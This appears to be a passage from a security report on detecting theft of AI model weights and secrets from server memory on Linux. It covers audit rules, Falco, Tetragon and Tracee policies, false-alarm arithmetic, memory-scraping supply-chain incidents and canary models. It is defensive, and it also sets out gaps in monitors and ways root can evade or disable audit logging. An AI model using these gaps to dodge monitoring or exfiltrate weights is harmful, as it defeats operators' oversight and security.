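Reading memory through /proc is an established way to steal passwords and access tokens. *OS Credential Dumping* (2020), an entry in MITRE's ATT&CK catalogue of attackers' methods, lists several programs that do this. One of them, TeamPCP Cloud Stealer, reads /proc/pid/mem to take secrets from a process that runs automated build jobs. None of the listed examples involves model weights, but an attacker could use the same interface to read weights from memory.

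MITRE's detection strategy for this method is DET0593, which Y-Security's *DET0593 Detecting OS Credential Dumping via /proc Filesystem Access on Linux* (2025) reproduces. It combines four sources of data:

- audit records of programs opening and reading files, especially /proc/pid/mem and /proc/pid/maps
- audit records of writes to files
- audit records of ptrace or process_vm_readv
- records of new processes from Sysmon, a separate monitoring program

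The operator chooses the paths, program names, user accounts and time window. The strategy covers all three standard interfaces, which makes it a good checklist for a model server, but it is not a finished rule. It also requires logging every read call, which few operators could do. The strategy also looks for memory access combined with privilege escalation or known credential-stealing programs, but an administrator who already has root doesn't need to escalate and may use an ordinary debugger.

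MITRE ATT&CK's companion *Detection Strategy for Ptrace-Based Process Injection on Linux* (2025) focuses on changes to another process's memory. Its alert for a program that traces a process it doesn't normally debug would also apply to memory theft, but most of its other signs would be absent if the attacker only reads.

Elastic has published a ready-made query, *Manual Memory Dumping via Proc Filesystem* (2025). It raises an alert when a process starts and meets two conditions:

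1. Its name is cat, grep, tail, less, more, egrep or fgrep.
2. Its command line contains a path of the form `/proc/*/mem`.

This catches someone typing an obvious command. It misses debuggers, Python scripts and compiled programs, as well as reads made through process_vm_readv or ptrace. It also triggers when the command starts, whether or not the read succeeds. A plain `cat` of this file usually fails because it starts reading at address zero, where a process normally has no memory.

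In July 2025 Elastic rated the alert as low severity, with a risk score of 21 out of 100. By March 2026 it had raised the rating to high, with a score of 73, and added audit data as a source, but the seven program names were the same. The higher rating makes sense because there are few good reasons to run such a command on a production server, but it doesn't make the absence of an alert more reassuring.

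Elastic's *Suspicious /proc/maps Discovery* (2024) takes the same approach to the list of memory regions and adds awk to the program names. It exempts security products and incident-response scripts that read the file legitimately. A third query, *Potential Linux Credential Dumping via Proc Filesystem*, looks for the program ps followed within a minute by the program strings, with particular arguments. Despite its title, it doesn't examine memory access, and it seems to describe the behavior of a single tool.

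On a model server, an alert on every record labeled `model_read` or `model_attach` would cover far more than these queries do, because it depends on the system call, whichever program makes it. The operator would then have to handle the alerts that legitimate callers trigger.

### Locking the rules

An attacker with root access in user space can ordinarily delete audit rules or switch auditing off. The command `auditctl -e 2` locks the configuration until the next reboot. The kernel then rejects every change, even from root, and records the attempt. The command must run after all the other rules have loaded. Debian's *README-rules*, a guide to the audit project's sample rules, reserves the final group of rule files for it.

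The lock makes some of the narrower rules above impractical. A rule that contains the model server's process ID stops working when the server restarts, and the operator can't replace it without rebooting the machine. Rules that filter only by system call or account don't have this problem.

The lock protects only the kernel's audit configuration. Root can still read the model server's memory, although the rules will record it. Root can also stop auditd, change its settings, alter the log file, or edit the rule files and reboot. The daemon writes a record when it shuts down normally and when it successfully reloads its settings. The lock does not reliably protect against an attacker who can run code in the kernel, because it is itself a setting in kernel memory.

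### When logging fails

The operator also has to decide what the kernel should do when it can't record an event because the queue is full, memory has run out or it can't pass records to the daemon. If the failure setting is 0, the kernel does nothing. At 1, the default, it prints a message to the kernel log, and at 2 it halts the machine with a kernel panic. Ubuntu's manual suggests 2 for secure environments. The lock covers this setting, so root can't relax it later.

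The daemon has its own settings for a full disk, a write error and an overflow of its internal queue. Grubb's *auditd.conf(5)* (2025) describes the main choices:

- `ignore` lets the machine carry on.
- `syslog` sends a warning to the system log.
- `suspend` stops the daemon from writing records, or from passing them on if the internal queue is full, but leaves the machine running.
- `single` puts the machine into single-user mode, for maintenance at the console.
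- `halt` shuts it down.

`suspend` is a bad choice for detecting theft, because the model server keeps running without a log. For sites that must deny access when they can't keep an audit trail, Grubb recommends setting the full-disk action to `single` or `halt`, keeping the log on a separate partition, and writing each record to disk immediately. By default the daemon writes to disk in batches, so a power failure can destroy the latest records.

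Stopping the machine prevents a thief from filling the disk and then working unrecorded, but it also lets anyone who can generate enough audit records take the model out of service. An operator with many interchangeable servers can accept that risk more easily than one with a single server. Unlike the kernel's setting, the daemon's settings are in an ordinary file that root can edit, so `halt` protects more against accidents and clumsy attackers than against a careful administrator.

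### Forwarding records

Someone with root on the model server can alter the local log, but not a copy that has already reached a machine they can't access. The Go-Audit guide describes sending records off the host as soon as possible and keeping the alert logic on the receiving side, where an intruder on the server can't read it.

The standard forwarding plug-in's settings need review before use. According to Ubuntu's manual for its configuration file, the plug-in sends records as unencrypted text by default, but it can use Kerberos for authentication and encryption. In `immediate` mode, it tries to send each record straight away. In `forward` mode, it saves records to disk first, which helps them survive a network failure but leaves a queue on the host.

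The manual lists two different default responses to a network failure, a warning and a stop. The configuration file in CentOS's *audisp remote* uses `stop`, with a limit of three attempts or five seconds per record. With that setting, a short network fault can stop the forwarding of audit records while the model server continues to answer requests.

A regular heartbeat message lets the receiving machine detect when a sender has gone silent. Ubuntu's manual recommends sending one at half the receiver's idle limit, which is how long a connection can be silent before the receiver treats it as dead. Both settings are off by default, so the operator has to set the heartbeat on the sender and the idle limit on the receiver.

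## Runtime alerts from Falco, Tetragon and Tracee

Falco, Tetragon and Tracee are open-source runtime security tools for Linux. They compare events with rules as they happen and can raise an alert within moments, whereas an audit record stays in a log until someone searches for it. With default settings, Falco raises an alert when one program attaches to another with ptrace, and Tracee does so when a program opens /proc/pid/mem. Tetragon does neither until the operator gives it a policy. None of the default alerts covers process_vm_readv.

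### From kernel event to alert

Galletta (2026), in *Enforcement of In-Kernel Stateful Security Policies via eBPF*, explains the machinery that these tools share. An event becomes an alert in these steps:

1. The tool asks the kernel to load a small eBPF program.
2. The kernel's verifier checks the program and rejects it if it might read memory out of bounds or never finish.
3. The kernel translates the program into the processor's own instructions, and the tool attaches it to a hook point.
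4. Whenever a process reaches the hook point, the program runs and collects details such as the caller and the target. It can discard events of no interest.
5. The program writes the remaining events to a ring buffer, a fixed-size queue that the kernel shares with user space. If the queue fills up, events can be lost.
6. A background program in user space reads the queue, adds context and compares each event with its rules. A match produces an alert.

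Falco applies its rules at step 6. Tetragon can apply most of its filters at step 4, so fewer events enter the queue. Falco collects events with either its own kernel module or an eBPF program. Version 0.44 removed an older eBPF collector.

The program at the hook point delays every operation that passes through it. Galletta measured this delay for BPFence, a research tool that enforces policies with eBPF, on a laptop running Linux 6.8. Opening and closing a file took 1,318 nanoseconds without monitoring. A simple policy that checked the file's path added 240 nanoseconds, and one that checked only a number added 71. With the path check, a server that opens and closes 10,000 files a second would spend about 2.4 milliseconds of processor time per second on monitoring. Falco and Tetragon will add different delays, but the access-check hook is probably the faster choice because a policy there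 can work with numbers alone.

### What these tools add to auditd

Context in an alert can save an investigator a lot of time. An audit record of a debugger attaching to the model server gives the parent's process number, which may no longer identify the parent by the time anyone looks. The alerts in Falco's *Default Rules* can include the names of the parent and earlier ancestors, the terminal, the full command and the login identity. A debugger that descends from an administrator's login session needs a different response from one that descends from a web application.

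Falco also adds the container's ID, name and image through a plug-in updated in version 0.43. Tetragon can report a process's ancestors too, but only if the operator sets the `--enable-ancestors` flag, according to its *Upgrade notes*.

The other difference is the ability to block operations. The audit system can't refuse a system call, and its strongest response is to halt the machine. An eBPF program at an LSM hook can return an error, which makes the kernel refuse the operation before it happens. Tetragon can block operations this way, while Falco only raises alerts.

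### What Falco collects

A Falco rule can test only the events that Falco collects. Falco's *Supported Events* lists them with their contents:

| System call | Collected by default | Contents of the event |
|---|---|---|
| ptrace | Yes | Result, type of request, target's process number, address and data |
| process_vm_readv | Yes | Result, target's process number, data |
| open, openat, openat2 | Yes | Path, access flags, result |
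| read, pread, readv, preadv | No | Result, open file, size, data; for pread and preadv also the position |
| preadv2 | Yes | Only that the call took place |

Like the audit record, Falco's event for process_vm_readv identifies the process the caller read and how much it read, but doesn't include addresses.

The new data field holds the beginning of what the caller copied, 80 bytes by default. From a model server, that might be a few dozen weights, part of a user's prompt or an access token. A rule should leave this field out of its alert text, or every system that stores the alert will also store some of the copied data.

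Falco does not collect ordinary reads by default because there are too many of them. An operator who wants to measure how much a program read through /proc/pid/mem must turn on their collection with the `base_syscalls.all` setting. The event list still recommends the `-A` switch for this, but Falco removed that switch in version 0.41. Falco tracks open files, so each read event includes the file's path, whereas with audit records the investigator has to match reads to files. The overhead on a busy server may be high. Even with this setting, Falco treats preadv2 as a "generic event", recording that the call occurred but not its arguments. Opening the file is therefore the more dependable event for an alert, because it comes before any kind of read.

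### What the default rules miss

Falco has 90 rules, according to its July 2025 overview (Falco, 2025). The release package includes 25 of them, two of which concern ptrace. The operator has to install the other 65 separately.

"PTRACE attached to process" is the most useful default rule for a model server. Its description and MITRE tag refer to injecting code into another process, so an on-call engineer may check the server for altered code without considering that someone copied its memory. One successful attachment also triggers several alerts at once. Operators can exempt known debuggers through the `known_ptrace_procs` template.

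"PTRACE anti-debug attempt" triggers when a program asks its parent to trace it. Malware does this to keep other debuggers out, which explains the name. Debuggers also start programs this way, so restarting the model server under one should trigger the rule, which makes the alert more serious on a model-serving host than its name suggests.

Falco collects events for both process_vm_readv and /proc/pid/mem, but none of Falco's 25 default rules covers them. A user-space attacker with root could therefore copy the server's memory through either interface without triggering an alert. The default rules for "sensitive files" cover files such as password files, not process memory.

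### A Falco rule for /proc/pid/mem

This rule fills one of the gaps:

```yaml
- list: known_memory_readers
  items: []

- rule: Model server memory opened
  desc: A program opened another process's memory through /proc
  condition: >
    open_read
    and fd.name contains /proc/
    and fd.name endswith /mem
    and fd.name != /proc/self/mem
    and not proc.exepath in (known_memory_readers)
  output: >
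    Process memory opened | file=%fd.name exe=%proc.exepath
    command=%proc.cmdline parent=%proc.pname gparent=%proc.aname[2]
    user=%user.name loginuid=%user.loginuid container=%container.id
  priority: CRITICAL
  tags: [host, container, mitre_credential_access, T1003.007]
```

The condition `open_read`, from Falco's default rules, matches any successful opening of a file for reading. The two path tests are deliberately loose because Linux also exposes the same memory under each thread's directory, as /proc/pid/task/tid/mem, and monitoring containers often mount the host's /proc elsewhere, such as at /host/proc. A rule that matched only `/proc/*/mem` would miss both. Excluding /proc/self/mem filters out programs that open their own memory.

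Many older rules also contain the `evt.dir` field, which separates the start of a system call from its end. According to Falco's *Changelog*, Falco has warned about this field since version 0.42, so new rules should omit it.

The rule covers every process on the host, because the path contains a process ID that changes when the server restarts. This helps on a machine that runs little besides the model server, because reads of the server's helper processes are also suspicious. On a shared machine, the server's start-up script could write the current ID into the rule. The rule relies on system call events, so the argument race and io_uring both limit what it can detect.

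The condition `evt.type = process_vm_readv and evt.rawres > 0` matches every `process_vm_readv` call that copied at least one byte. To cover whole-machine memory, an operator can add `fd.name = /proc/kcore` to a separate file rule.

Falco evaluates one event at a time, as Galletta points out, so the system that receives its alerts has to add up the 66 calls that would copy a 140 GB model. BPFence keeps track of earlier events. A rule in its language could, for example, treat opening /proc/pid/mem more severely if the same process had already opened the list of memory regions.

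Falco needs a separate program to respond to its alerts. Douglas (2024) describes one such response engine, Falco Talon. Because Talon acts only after an alert, some of the copying will already have happened, but it could still cut the machine's network connection before the data leaves.

### A Tetragon policy on the access check

Tetragon belongs to Cilium, a family of networking and security projects. By default it reports only processes starting and ending. For anything else it needs a tracing policy, a text file that specifies a hook point, the arguments to read there, the events to select and the action to take.

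The LSM hook for the access check is the obvious choice, because all three standard interfaces reach it. This policy selects attach-level access to one process, here number 4242:

```yaml
apiVersion: cilium.io/v1alpha1
kind: TracingPolicy
metadata:
  name: "model-memory-access"
spec:
  kprobes:
  - call: "security_ptrace_access_check"
    syscall: false
    args:
    - index: 0
      type: "int"
      resolve: "tgid"
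      label: "target"
    - index: 1
      type: "uint32"
      label: "mode"
    selectors:
    - matchArgs:
      - index: 0
        operator: "Equal"
        values: ["4242"]
      - index: 1
        operator: "Mask"
        values: ["2"]
```

The function's first argument is the kernel's description of the target process. The `resolve` line extracts the process ID from it, using a feature Cilium lists among Tetragon's 2025 additions. This is the host's ID for the process even when the caller is in a container with its own numbering, which avoids a weakness of the audit rule for `process_vm_readv`. The second argument is the mode, and `Mask` tests only its "attach" bit, which has the value 2.

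The policy attaches a kprobe to the function that calls the security modules. The kprobe runs before any module returns a decision, so the policy reports attempts that Yama then denies, but not those that fail earlier in the access check.

Tetragon also has a `matchPIDs` selector, which matches the process making the call. A policy that listed the model server's PID there would report the server's reads of other processes but miss any reads of the server's own memory by other processes.

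The process ID 4242 no longer matches the server after a restart, so the policy must be updated each time. Tetragon can replace a policy while it runs, whereas changing locked audit rules requires a reboot. If the server has its own account, the policy could instead extract the target's user ID with `resolve: "cred.uid.val"` and compare that. This version keeps working after restarts and also covers a server with several worker processes. Both versions depend on the kernel's internal structures, so the operator should try the policy on a test process after each upgrade of Tetragon or the kernel.

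Adding a second entry, for `security_ptrace_traceme`, extends the policy to tracing that the target requests. A third, for the system call `process_vm_readv`, can report the return value and so the number of bytes copied. As with audit rules, the operator has to name the 32-bit version of a system call separately, because Tetragon translates an ordinary system call name to its 64-bit version only. The access-check entry doesn't need this, since both versions reach the same function.

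The notes for Tetragon's April 2026 release list new selectors. `matchParentBinaries` selects events by the program that started the caller, so an operator could exempt a crash reporter only when the proper service launched it. A host selector limits a policy to certain machines, such as those with GPUs.

### Logging, denying and killing

The policy above only logs. Adding an action changes what happens to the reader:

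- With `Override` and an error value of -1, the kernel returns "operation not permitted" and the read doesn't take place.
- With `Sigkill`, the kernel kills the calling process.

Galletta treats kprobes as suitable only for observation and LSM hooks as the place to refuse an operation. However, Tetragon can use a kprobe to override the result of the kernel's security functions on many kernels. Tetragon also added a dedicated sensor for LSM hooks in 2024, which its *v1.2.0 Releases notes* list as a major change.

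Denying the read is the only response that reliably acts before any data is copied. By the time Tetragon kills the reading process, the kernel may already have copied some of the data into that process's memory. Killing the process normally discards that memory, along with evidence an investigator might have wanted.

Mistakes also do more harm as the response gets stronger. A mistaken log entry wastes a few minutes, and a mistaken denial stops an engineer from debugging a server that has hung. A mistaken kill could take down part of the model server if its worker processes read one another's memory. Cilium describes enforcement modes for testing policies, so an operator can see what a policy would have blocked before enforcing it. A sensible order is to log for some weeks, exempt the legitimate callers, and then deny. Killing the calling process adds little once the kernel has refused the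 memory read.

Tetragon can deny access much as Yama's setting 3 does, but it can also protect a single process and make exceptions for chosen programs. It is weaker against root, because an administrator can remove a Tetragon policy, whereas Yama's setting 3 stays in force until reboot. Tetragon can keep enforcing a policy while its user-space program restarts or fails, but this protects against crashes more than against a determined administrator.

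### Credentials from an earlier moment

A Tetragon event reports the user ID and capabilities of the calling process, but these may be out of date. Tetragon's *Threat Model* explains that Tetragon records credentials only when a process starts a program, and only for the main thread. If the process changes its identity later, its events still show the old identity.

In the common case, an administrator runs a debugger through sudo, so the debugger starts as root and Tetragon correctly records root. But if a program starts under an ordinary account and gains privileges while running, its events look like the work of an unprivileged user.

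A policy for memory reads should therefore not filter on the caller's credentials, because a rule that reported only root would drop these events. Without such a filter, the stale identity can help. An ordinary user's attempt to read another user's process memory normally fails before the access-check hook. If an event there shows an ordinary user, the caller either had CAP_SYS_PTRACE or gained privileges after it started. Both cases deserve investigation.

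An audit record of the same call contains the caller's user ID at that time. If both tools are running, an investigator can match their records by process ID and time, then compare them.

### Tracee's memory events

Tracee's ready-made detections are called signatures. The default set includes `proc_mem_access`, which detects memory access through /proc. Aqua Security gives it a severity of 3 and lists debugging, crash investigation and performance profiling among the legitimate causes. The alert doesn't show how much memory the program then read.

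Tracee's ptrace signature detects writes to another process's memory but not reads. According to Aqua Security's *Ptrace Code Injection*, it triggers on two request types, PTRACE_POKETEXT and PTRACE_POKEDATA, both of which write to the target's memory. A program that attaches and only reads makes neither request. The same page lists a companion signature for code injection through process_vm_writev, which also writes to memory.

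For reads through ptrace or process_vm_readv, the operator has to use Tracee's plain system call events. The process_vm_readv event includes the addresses, which neither the audit record nor Falco's event provides. An investigator could use them to work out whether the caller copied the region that held the weights or other memory, but the argument race makes them better as a lead than as proof. A plain event also doesn't indicate whether the call was suspicious, so the operator or the system that receives the events has to supply the alert rule.

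Falco and Tracee therefore have nearly opposite gaps. A host running both with default settings would raise alerts for ptrace attachment and /proc/pid/mem, but not for process_vm_readv. Running two tools to avoid writing a few lines of configuration seems a poor choice, especially since each adds work to the same kernel operations.

### A monitor built for inference servers

The Vector Institute's *vigil* is an eBPF tool for servers that run AI models. It recognises programs such as Ollama, vLLM and llama.cpp by their names or command lines, attaches to them automatically and compares each program's behaviour with its stored profile. It can block operations that depart from the profile.

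The hooks listed for vigil don't cover memory reads by another process. It monitors the openat, connect, execve and mmap system calls, and its LSM hooks cover opening files, connecting and starting programs. The list doesn't include ptrace, process_vm_readv or an access check. The file-open hook could in principle catch a process opening /proc/pid/mem, but vigil attaches to the serving processes, and a different process would be opening the file.

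The tool is better suited to detecting malicious code inside the serving process, which rules about memory access cannot catch. A model server that connects to an unfamiliar address or starts a shell would depart from its profile, and vigil could block the connection. An operator could reasonably run vigil alongside a tool that monitors the access check, but not in place of one.

### Choosing and testing

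Galletta also compared BPFence with published Falco and Tetragon rules, but only on what each policy language can express, not on which tool detects more memory reads. An operator can test detection directly by starting a harmless process, reading its memory once through each of the three interfaces, and counting the alerts. This takes minutes and is worth repeating after each upgrade, since upgrades are frequent. Falco had reached version 0.45.2 by late November 2026.

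| Tool | Hook points | Default coverage of memory reads | Work needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Falco 0.45.2 | System calls | ptrace attachment, and tracing at the target's request under the "anti-debug" rule | Rules for /proc/pid/mem and process_vm_readv; a separate program for any response |
| Tetragon, April 2026 release | Kernel functions, tracepoints and LSM hooks that the operator chooses | None | A policy on the access check, with the target's process number or account; an action if it should block |
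| Tracee | File-open hook for its /proc signature; system calls for other events | Opening of /proc/pid/mem | Alert rules for the ptrace and process_vm_readv events |
| vigil | System calls and LSM hooks for files, connections and new programs, plus memory mapping | None by another process | A second tool for the access check |

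## Telling theft from legitimate memory reads

A monitor that reports a thief copying the model server's memory will also report an engineer profiling the server to find out why it is slow, because both may be root and both use the same interfaces. If thefts are only a small share of all memory reads (a low base rate), even a very accurate filter produces mostly false alarms.

### Software with a good reason to read memory

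Developers write much of their model-serving software in Python and often use a profiler to find out where a running program spends its time. One popular profiler, py-spy, reads the Python process's memory from outside the process. System settings may forbid this, but running py-spy as root often gets around the restriction, according to its documentation, *py-spy 0.4.2*. With `--subprocesses`, py-spy also attaches to every Python process that the target starts, so one command can read the memory of a dozen workers.

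The profiler *py-spy* uses the system call process_vm_readv to read another process's memory, according to the README in a copy of the project. Docker, a common program for running containers, usually blocks that call even for root, and the suggested remedy is to give the container the SYS_PTRACE capability. An operator who does this for a profiler also gives the capability to every other root program in the container.

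A profiler samples its target many times a second, so a minute of profiling can generate thousands of events. But it copies little data in total, because it mainly has to identify which functions are running. An alert threshold on bytes copied therefore works here too.

Debuggers such as gdb and cuda-gdb, NVIDIA's extension of gdb for GPU code, attach with ptrace. They usually read little memory unless the engineer asks for a full dump. Some crash handlers, which collect information about a failed program, can use any of the three standard interfaces. An investigator can check whether the target crashed just before the read.

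Checkpoint tools are much harder to distinguish from theft because they copy everything. CRIU (Checkpoint/Restore In Userspace) attaches to a process and saves its whole state to disk so that it can resume later, perhaps on another machine. On a model server, NVIDIA's cuda-checkpoint would first move the GPU data, including the weights, into host memory, and CRIU would then save it to a file. CRIU normally inserts code into the target process to do most of the copying, so a monitor may record the attachment but no large read. The operator has to protect the checkpoint file as carefully as the original weights.

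The highest event counts can come from libraries that pass messages between the processes of one job. Open MPI and UCX can both use process_vm_readv for large messages within a host, a technique known as cross-memory attach. A busy job could make thousands of these calls a second, and each may carry a lot of data, so a byte threshold can't distinguish them from theft. An operator can turn the technique off on serving hosts because both libraries have other ways to move data, but transfers will be somewhat slower. Exempting reads between processes of the same job would also prevent these false alarms, but it would exempt such reads by a compromised worker too.

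### A worked example with a thousand hosts

Suppose, for illustration, that an operator runs 1,000 hosts, each with 20 legitimate memory reads a day, for a total of 20,000 reads a day. A read here is one session between a program and its target, however many system calls it takes.

The operator also has an allowlist of known legitimate reads, which prevents 99.9 percent of false alerts. The remaining 20 a day add up to 7,300 a year. If one theft happens that year and the monitor reports it, 1 alert in 7,301 is real. Reviewing the alerts at ten minutes each would take more than three hours a day. After a few months of false alarms, the reviewer is unlikely to look closely at the real one.

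If the operator bans debugging and profiling on production hosts, and legitimate reads fall to one per host per year, the same allowlist leaves about one false alarm a year. If there is also one theft that year, about half of the alerts are real. Without the ban, the allowlist would have to clear all but one of 7.3 million legitimate reads to get the same result.

In practice, false alarms would arrive less evenly than this. A new version of a profiler might install itself at a different path and set off alerts on every host in a single day. StepSecurity, which sells monitoring for software build machines, describes a similar episode with network traffic. Its product flagged connections to Microsoft Defender, a legitimate security product, because no job had made them before.

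### What an allowlist relies on

The simplest allowlist names the programs that may read memory. It is weak against a user-space root attacker, who can change a program's name or replace its file. Checking the file's cryptographic hash would catch a replacement, but not someone who runs the approved debugger, which an insider has good reason to use because it is already installed.

Evidence from outside the host is harder to falsify. For example, an operator can require approval for each debugging session, record the approved host and time on a separate system, and treat a read as legitimate only if it matches that record. Root on the model server doesn't give an intruder access to the approvals. But every read during an approved session passes this check, so an engineer with permission to debug a server could also copy its weights without being flagged.

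The login identity in the audit record can link a read to the engineer approved to make it, although root can often change that identity. The login identity can't distinguish the engineer from someone who has stolen the engineer's account.

These conditions work better in combination, so the allowlist could clear a read only if the program, engineer, host and time all match the approval. Even then, the operator should limit how much data the program can read.

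An operator who doesn't know which reads are normal can find out from the logs. *Syscall Auditing in Production with Go-Audit* describes doing this for network connections by collecting a week of logs from each type of machine, counting the connections, and reviewing the rarest and the most common. The method should suit memory reads better, since there are far fewer kinds of them. However, a theft already under way during that week could end up on the list of approved reads.

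Removing debugging tools from production hosts reduces the number of legitimate memory reads, leaving few to exempt through the allowlist. An attacker can bring a tool, but adding an unfamiliar program to the host creates another event to detect. Engineers still need somewhere to debug, and a second server with the same weights would carry the same risk of theft. For many faults, a test server with randomly generated weights would work just as well without exposing the real ones.

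The Go-Audit guide suggests using seccomp to block a behaviour once its alert no longer produces false positives. Seccomp is a kernel feature that denies chosen system calls to a program and its child processes. It works well for containers but does less to stop an administrator who logs in to the host, because that session normally runs without the restriction.

### What exposed real thefts from memory

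In the best-documented recent thefts from process memory, attackers took passwords and access tokens, not model weights. Most of these thefts happened on build runners, the temporary machines that build and test software automatically. In GitHub's build service, GitHub Actions, the Runner.Worker process holds a job's secrets unencrypted in memory, much as a model server holds its weights. Jobs often include "actions", reusable steps that other developers publish.

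On 14 March 2025, attackers altered tj-actions/changed-files, a GitHub action used by more than 23,000 repositories, according to Unit 42, Palo Alto Networks' research team. Esler (2025), in *tj-action/changed-files GitHub action was compromised*, dated the change to 16:57 UTC and reported that it affected all 361 tagged versions. The altered action downloaded a Python script and ran it as root (Sharma, 2025, *Harden-Runner detection*). The script read the memory of the Runner.Worker process through /proc/pid/mem, and the action printed the secrets the script found to the build log, which anyone could read on public repositories.

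Sharma works for StepSecurity, whose runner monitor, Harden-Runner, flagged the attack because a job had connected to an unfamiliar address. StepSecurity's *CI/CD Security* shows a reconstruction in which the download program curl contacts a GitHub site for sharing code snippets, from which the altered action fetched the memory-reading script. Network traffic before the read therefore triggered the alert, not the read itself or the secrets leaving. Sharma found no evidence that the leaked secrets went to any remote destination, so a monitor that watched only for stolen data leaving through a new connection would not have raised an alert.

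StepSecurity had confirmed the compromise by 17:00 UTC, but GitHub did not remove the action until 14:00 the next day.

*Lessons from AWS CodeBuild's Memory-Dump Incident (CVE-2025-8217)* (Kumar, 2025) reports that StepSecurity later repeated the attack in a controlled environment, and its Harden-Runner tool raised an alert on the memory access. This is good evidence that the read was detectable, but weaker evidence that anyone would have noticed it in March, because the vendor was testing its own tool against an attack it already knew about.

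In July 2025, Amazon Web Services (AWS) disclosed a similar theft from its build service, CodeBuild. Outside researchers had reported that a malicious code contribution could extract an access token from the build machine's memory, and while investigating, AWS (2025) discovered that an attacker had already done this. The attacker had used the token to add malicious code to Amazon Q Developer, an AI coding assistant, and AWS (2025) reported in a second bulletin that the code went out in a release. AWS advised customers to search their repository logs for unusual actions taken with the token, which would reveal a thief's use of the token but not the memory read itself.

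The next large case involved Trivy, a vulnerability scanner from Aqua Security, which also makes Tracee. In March 2026 the security company CrowdStrike noticed a spike in alerts about scripts on its customers' runners and traced them to Trivy's GitHub action. Attackers had altered 76 of its 77 tagged versions, according to CrowdStrike's *From Scanner to Stealer*. The malicious script ran before the real scanner, so the job appeared to succeed. CrowdStrike's product reacted to the combination of collecting credentials, encrypting the collected data and sending it out. The script read memory on GitHub's own Linux runners but searched files on runners that customers hosted themselves, so some of these alerts may not have involved a memory read.

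On 11 May 2026, attackers took a token from the memory of a runner belonging to TanStack, a family of web development libraries. Within minutes they had published 84 malicious versions of its packages (Linsley, *Postmortem*, 2026). A StepSecurity researcher publicly reported them within 20 minutes. OpenAI, one of the organisations that had to respond, reported no evidence that the attackers had compromised its production systems or intellectual property, but it replaced the certificates that identify its macOS applications as genuine (*Our response to the TanStack npm supply chain attack*, 2026).

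*5 Supply Chain Attacks in 48 Hours* (Kurmi, 2026) reports that two more campaigns read runner memory a week later. One used altered GitHub actions, and the other used a worm that spread through JavaScript packages. Kurmi argues that ordinary endpoint security agents can't detect such attacks because those agents don't run on GitHub's temporary runners. CrowdStrike's alerts in March show that some organisations do monitor their own runners.

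The most recent campaign began on 10 November 2026. The attackers used stolen GitHub tokens to add a script that collected secrets, cloud credentials and the runner's memory. StepSecurity's *WFX Phantom* reports that they then reversed the change and deleted the record of the job, usually within a minute. Zorz (2026), in *Check your GitHub repos*, reported that the script ran in more than 1,800 repositories. One sign of the theft is a missing number in the sequence of jobs. Lists of known malicious addresses stopped working within two days, because new copies of the script were sending the data through Telegram.

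In these accounts, people first noticed the attacks through an unfamiliar connection, a suspicious script, malicious packages or the misuse of a token, not through an alert on the memory read. Such alerts could still be useful. Many of the affected runners probably had no monitor that could raise one, and an attack that an alert stopped early might never reach the news.

StepSecurity now offers an alert for exactly this kind of read. StepSecurity's *Triaging Runner.Worker Memory Read* describes its false-positive rate as very low, without giving a number, and tells customers to treat an alert as a confirmed compromise unless they can identify a legitimate tool. To clear a read, the customer has to check that:

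- the program is a known tool
- a trusted author added it deliberately
- the author is using it for its stated purpose, and not on Runner.Worker in particular
- the program made no suspicious network connections during the job

The claim of few false alarms is plausible because a normal build job has no reason to read another process's memory. Legitimate reads are about as rare on a runner as on the illustrative hosts where the operator bans debugging. An AI company whose engineers profile live servers all day would probably get more false alarms from the same alert.

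### From stolen tokens to stolen weights

An access token fits in one line of a build log, but a thief who copies a 140 GB model from memory still has to get it off the machine. At 10 gigabits per second, the transfer takes almost two minutes.

This is a lot of data for a server that produces text. A server generating 10,000 tokens a second, at about 4 bytes each, would take 40 days to send 140 GB of answers, or 19 hours if formatting made the traffic fifty times larger. A sudden transfer of that size should stand out, unless the same host also sends backups or copies models to other servers.

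An alert about an unfamiliar connection exposed the tj-actions attack, and this kind of alert doesn't depend on traffic volume. It ought to work at least as well on a production model server as on a runner, because the server should contact only a short list of other machines. It does need a reliable baseline of normal traffic. According to StepSecurity, Harden-Runner doesn't raise the alert until its baseline for a job is stable.

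Combining the two signals would reduce false alarms considerably. In the illustrative example with 20 alerts a day, suppose a host has a 1 in 1,000 chance in any given hour of making a large but harmless transfer to an unfamiliar destination. If these transfers are independent of memory reads, only about seven of the year's 7,300 false alarms would be followed by one within an hour. The real figure would be somewhat higher, because an engineer may save a memory dump and then send it to a vendor for analysis.

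The combined alert is more accurate, but it arrives only after data has begun to leave. When a case is uncertain, StepSecurity advises replacing the secrets anyway, because replacing them does less harm than missing a theft. Operators can't revoke copied weights, so it is reasonable to record every read, send the read alerts to a queue for review, and use the combined alert to cut the server's outgoing connections automatically.

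Network volume doesn't help detect a thief who takes only credentials or prompts from the server's memory. The alert on the read may then be the only warning before someone uses them.

### Canary model files

A canary is a planted item that no legitimate user should touch, such as a false password in a file. Because legitimate use is close to zero, almost any alert deserves attention. NVIDIA's *Defending AI Model Files from Unauthorized Access with Canaries* applies the idea to models in Python's pickle format, which can contain code that runs when someone loads the file. It works as follows:

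1. A security engineer registers a unique internet hostname with a canary service.
2. The engineer adds code to a model file that looks up this hostname, and gives the file an attractive name.
3. The engineer puts the file in a private store where authorised users are unlikely to open it.
4. If someone loads the model, the code looks up the hostname, and the service sends an alert.

NVIDIA says well-placed canaries have few false positives and need almost no maintenance. An alert shows that someone loaded the planted file, which usually means an intruder has reached the store. It doesn't reveal memory reads, and a thief who copies the real weights from the model server never touches the canary. The alert also fires only if the thief loads the file on a machine that can make DNS lookups, which may happen long after the theft or never. NVIDIA prefers safer formats such as safetensors, which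 don't run code on loading, so an operator who uses only those would need a different kind of canary.

An operator could try the same approach with processes by running a decoy that resembles the model server but holds only random numbers. Legitimate software would have no reason to attach to it. The script in the tj-actions attack chose its target by searching the command lines of running processes for a name, and a similar search might find a decoy with a matching command line. The operator would need to exclude the decoy from crash handlers and automatic profilers. After that, a single attach-level event on it would be strong evidence of an intruder.

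## Lost and altered records

A memory read can match a monitoring rule and still leave nothing for an investigator to find. The tool may drop the record because it has too many events to handle. Ordinary programs can cause this overload, even by accident. Someone may also alter or delete the record before it reaches a safe place, though this usually requires root privileges or higher.

### Why a full queue loses records

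The audit system and the eBPF tools pass records from the kernel to a user-space program through a queue of limited size. Suppose a host generates 100,000 records a second and the user-space program can process 60,000. The extra 40,000 a second would fill the audit system's default queue of 64 entries in under two milliseconds, and a queue of a million entries in 25 seconds. A bigger queue helps with a short burst, but any queue will eventually fill if the overload continues.

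Once the queue is full, the kernel can either drop new records, which leaves gaps in the log, or make the programs that generate them wait. Waiting keeps the log complete but slows any program whose activity the tool records, including the model server.

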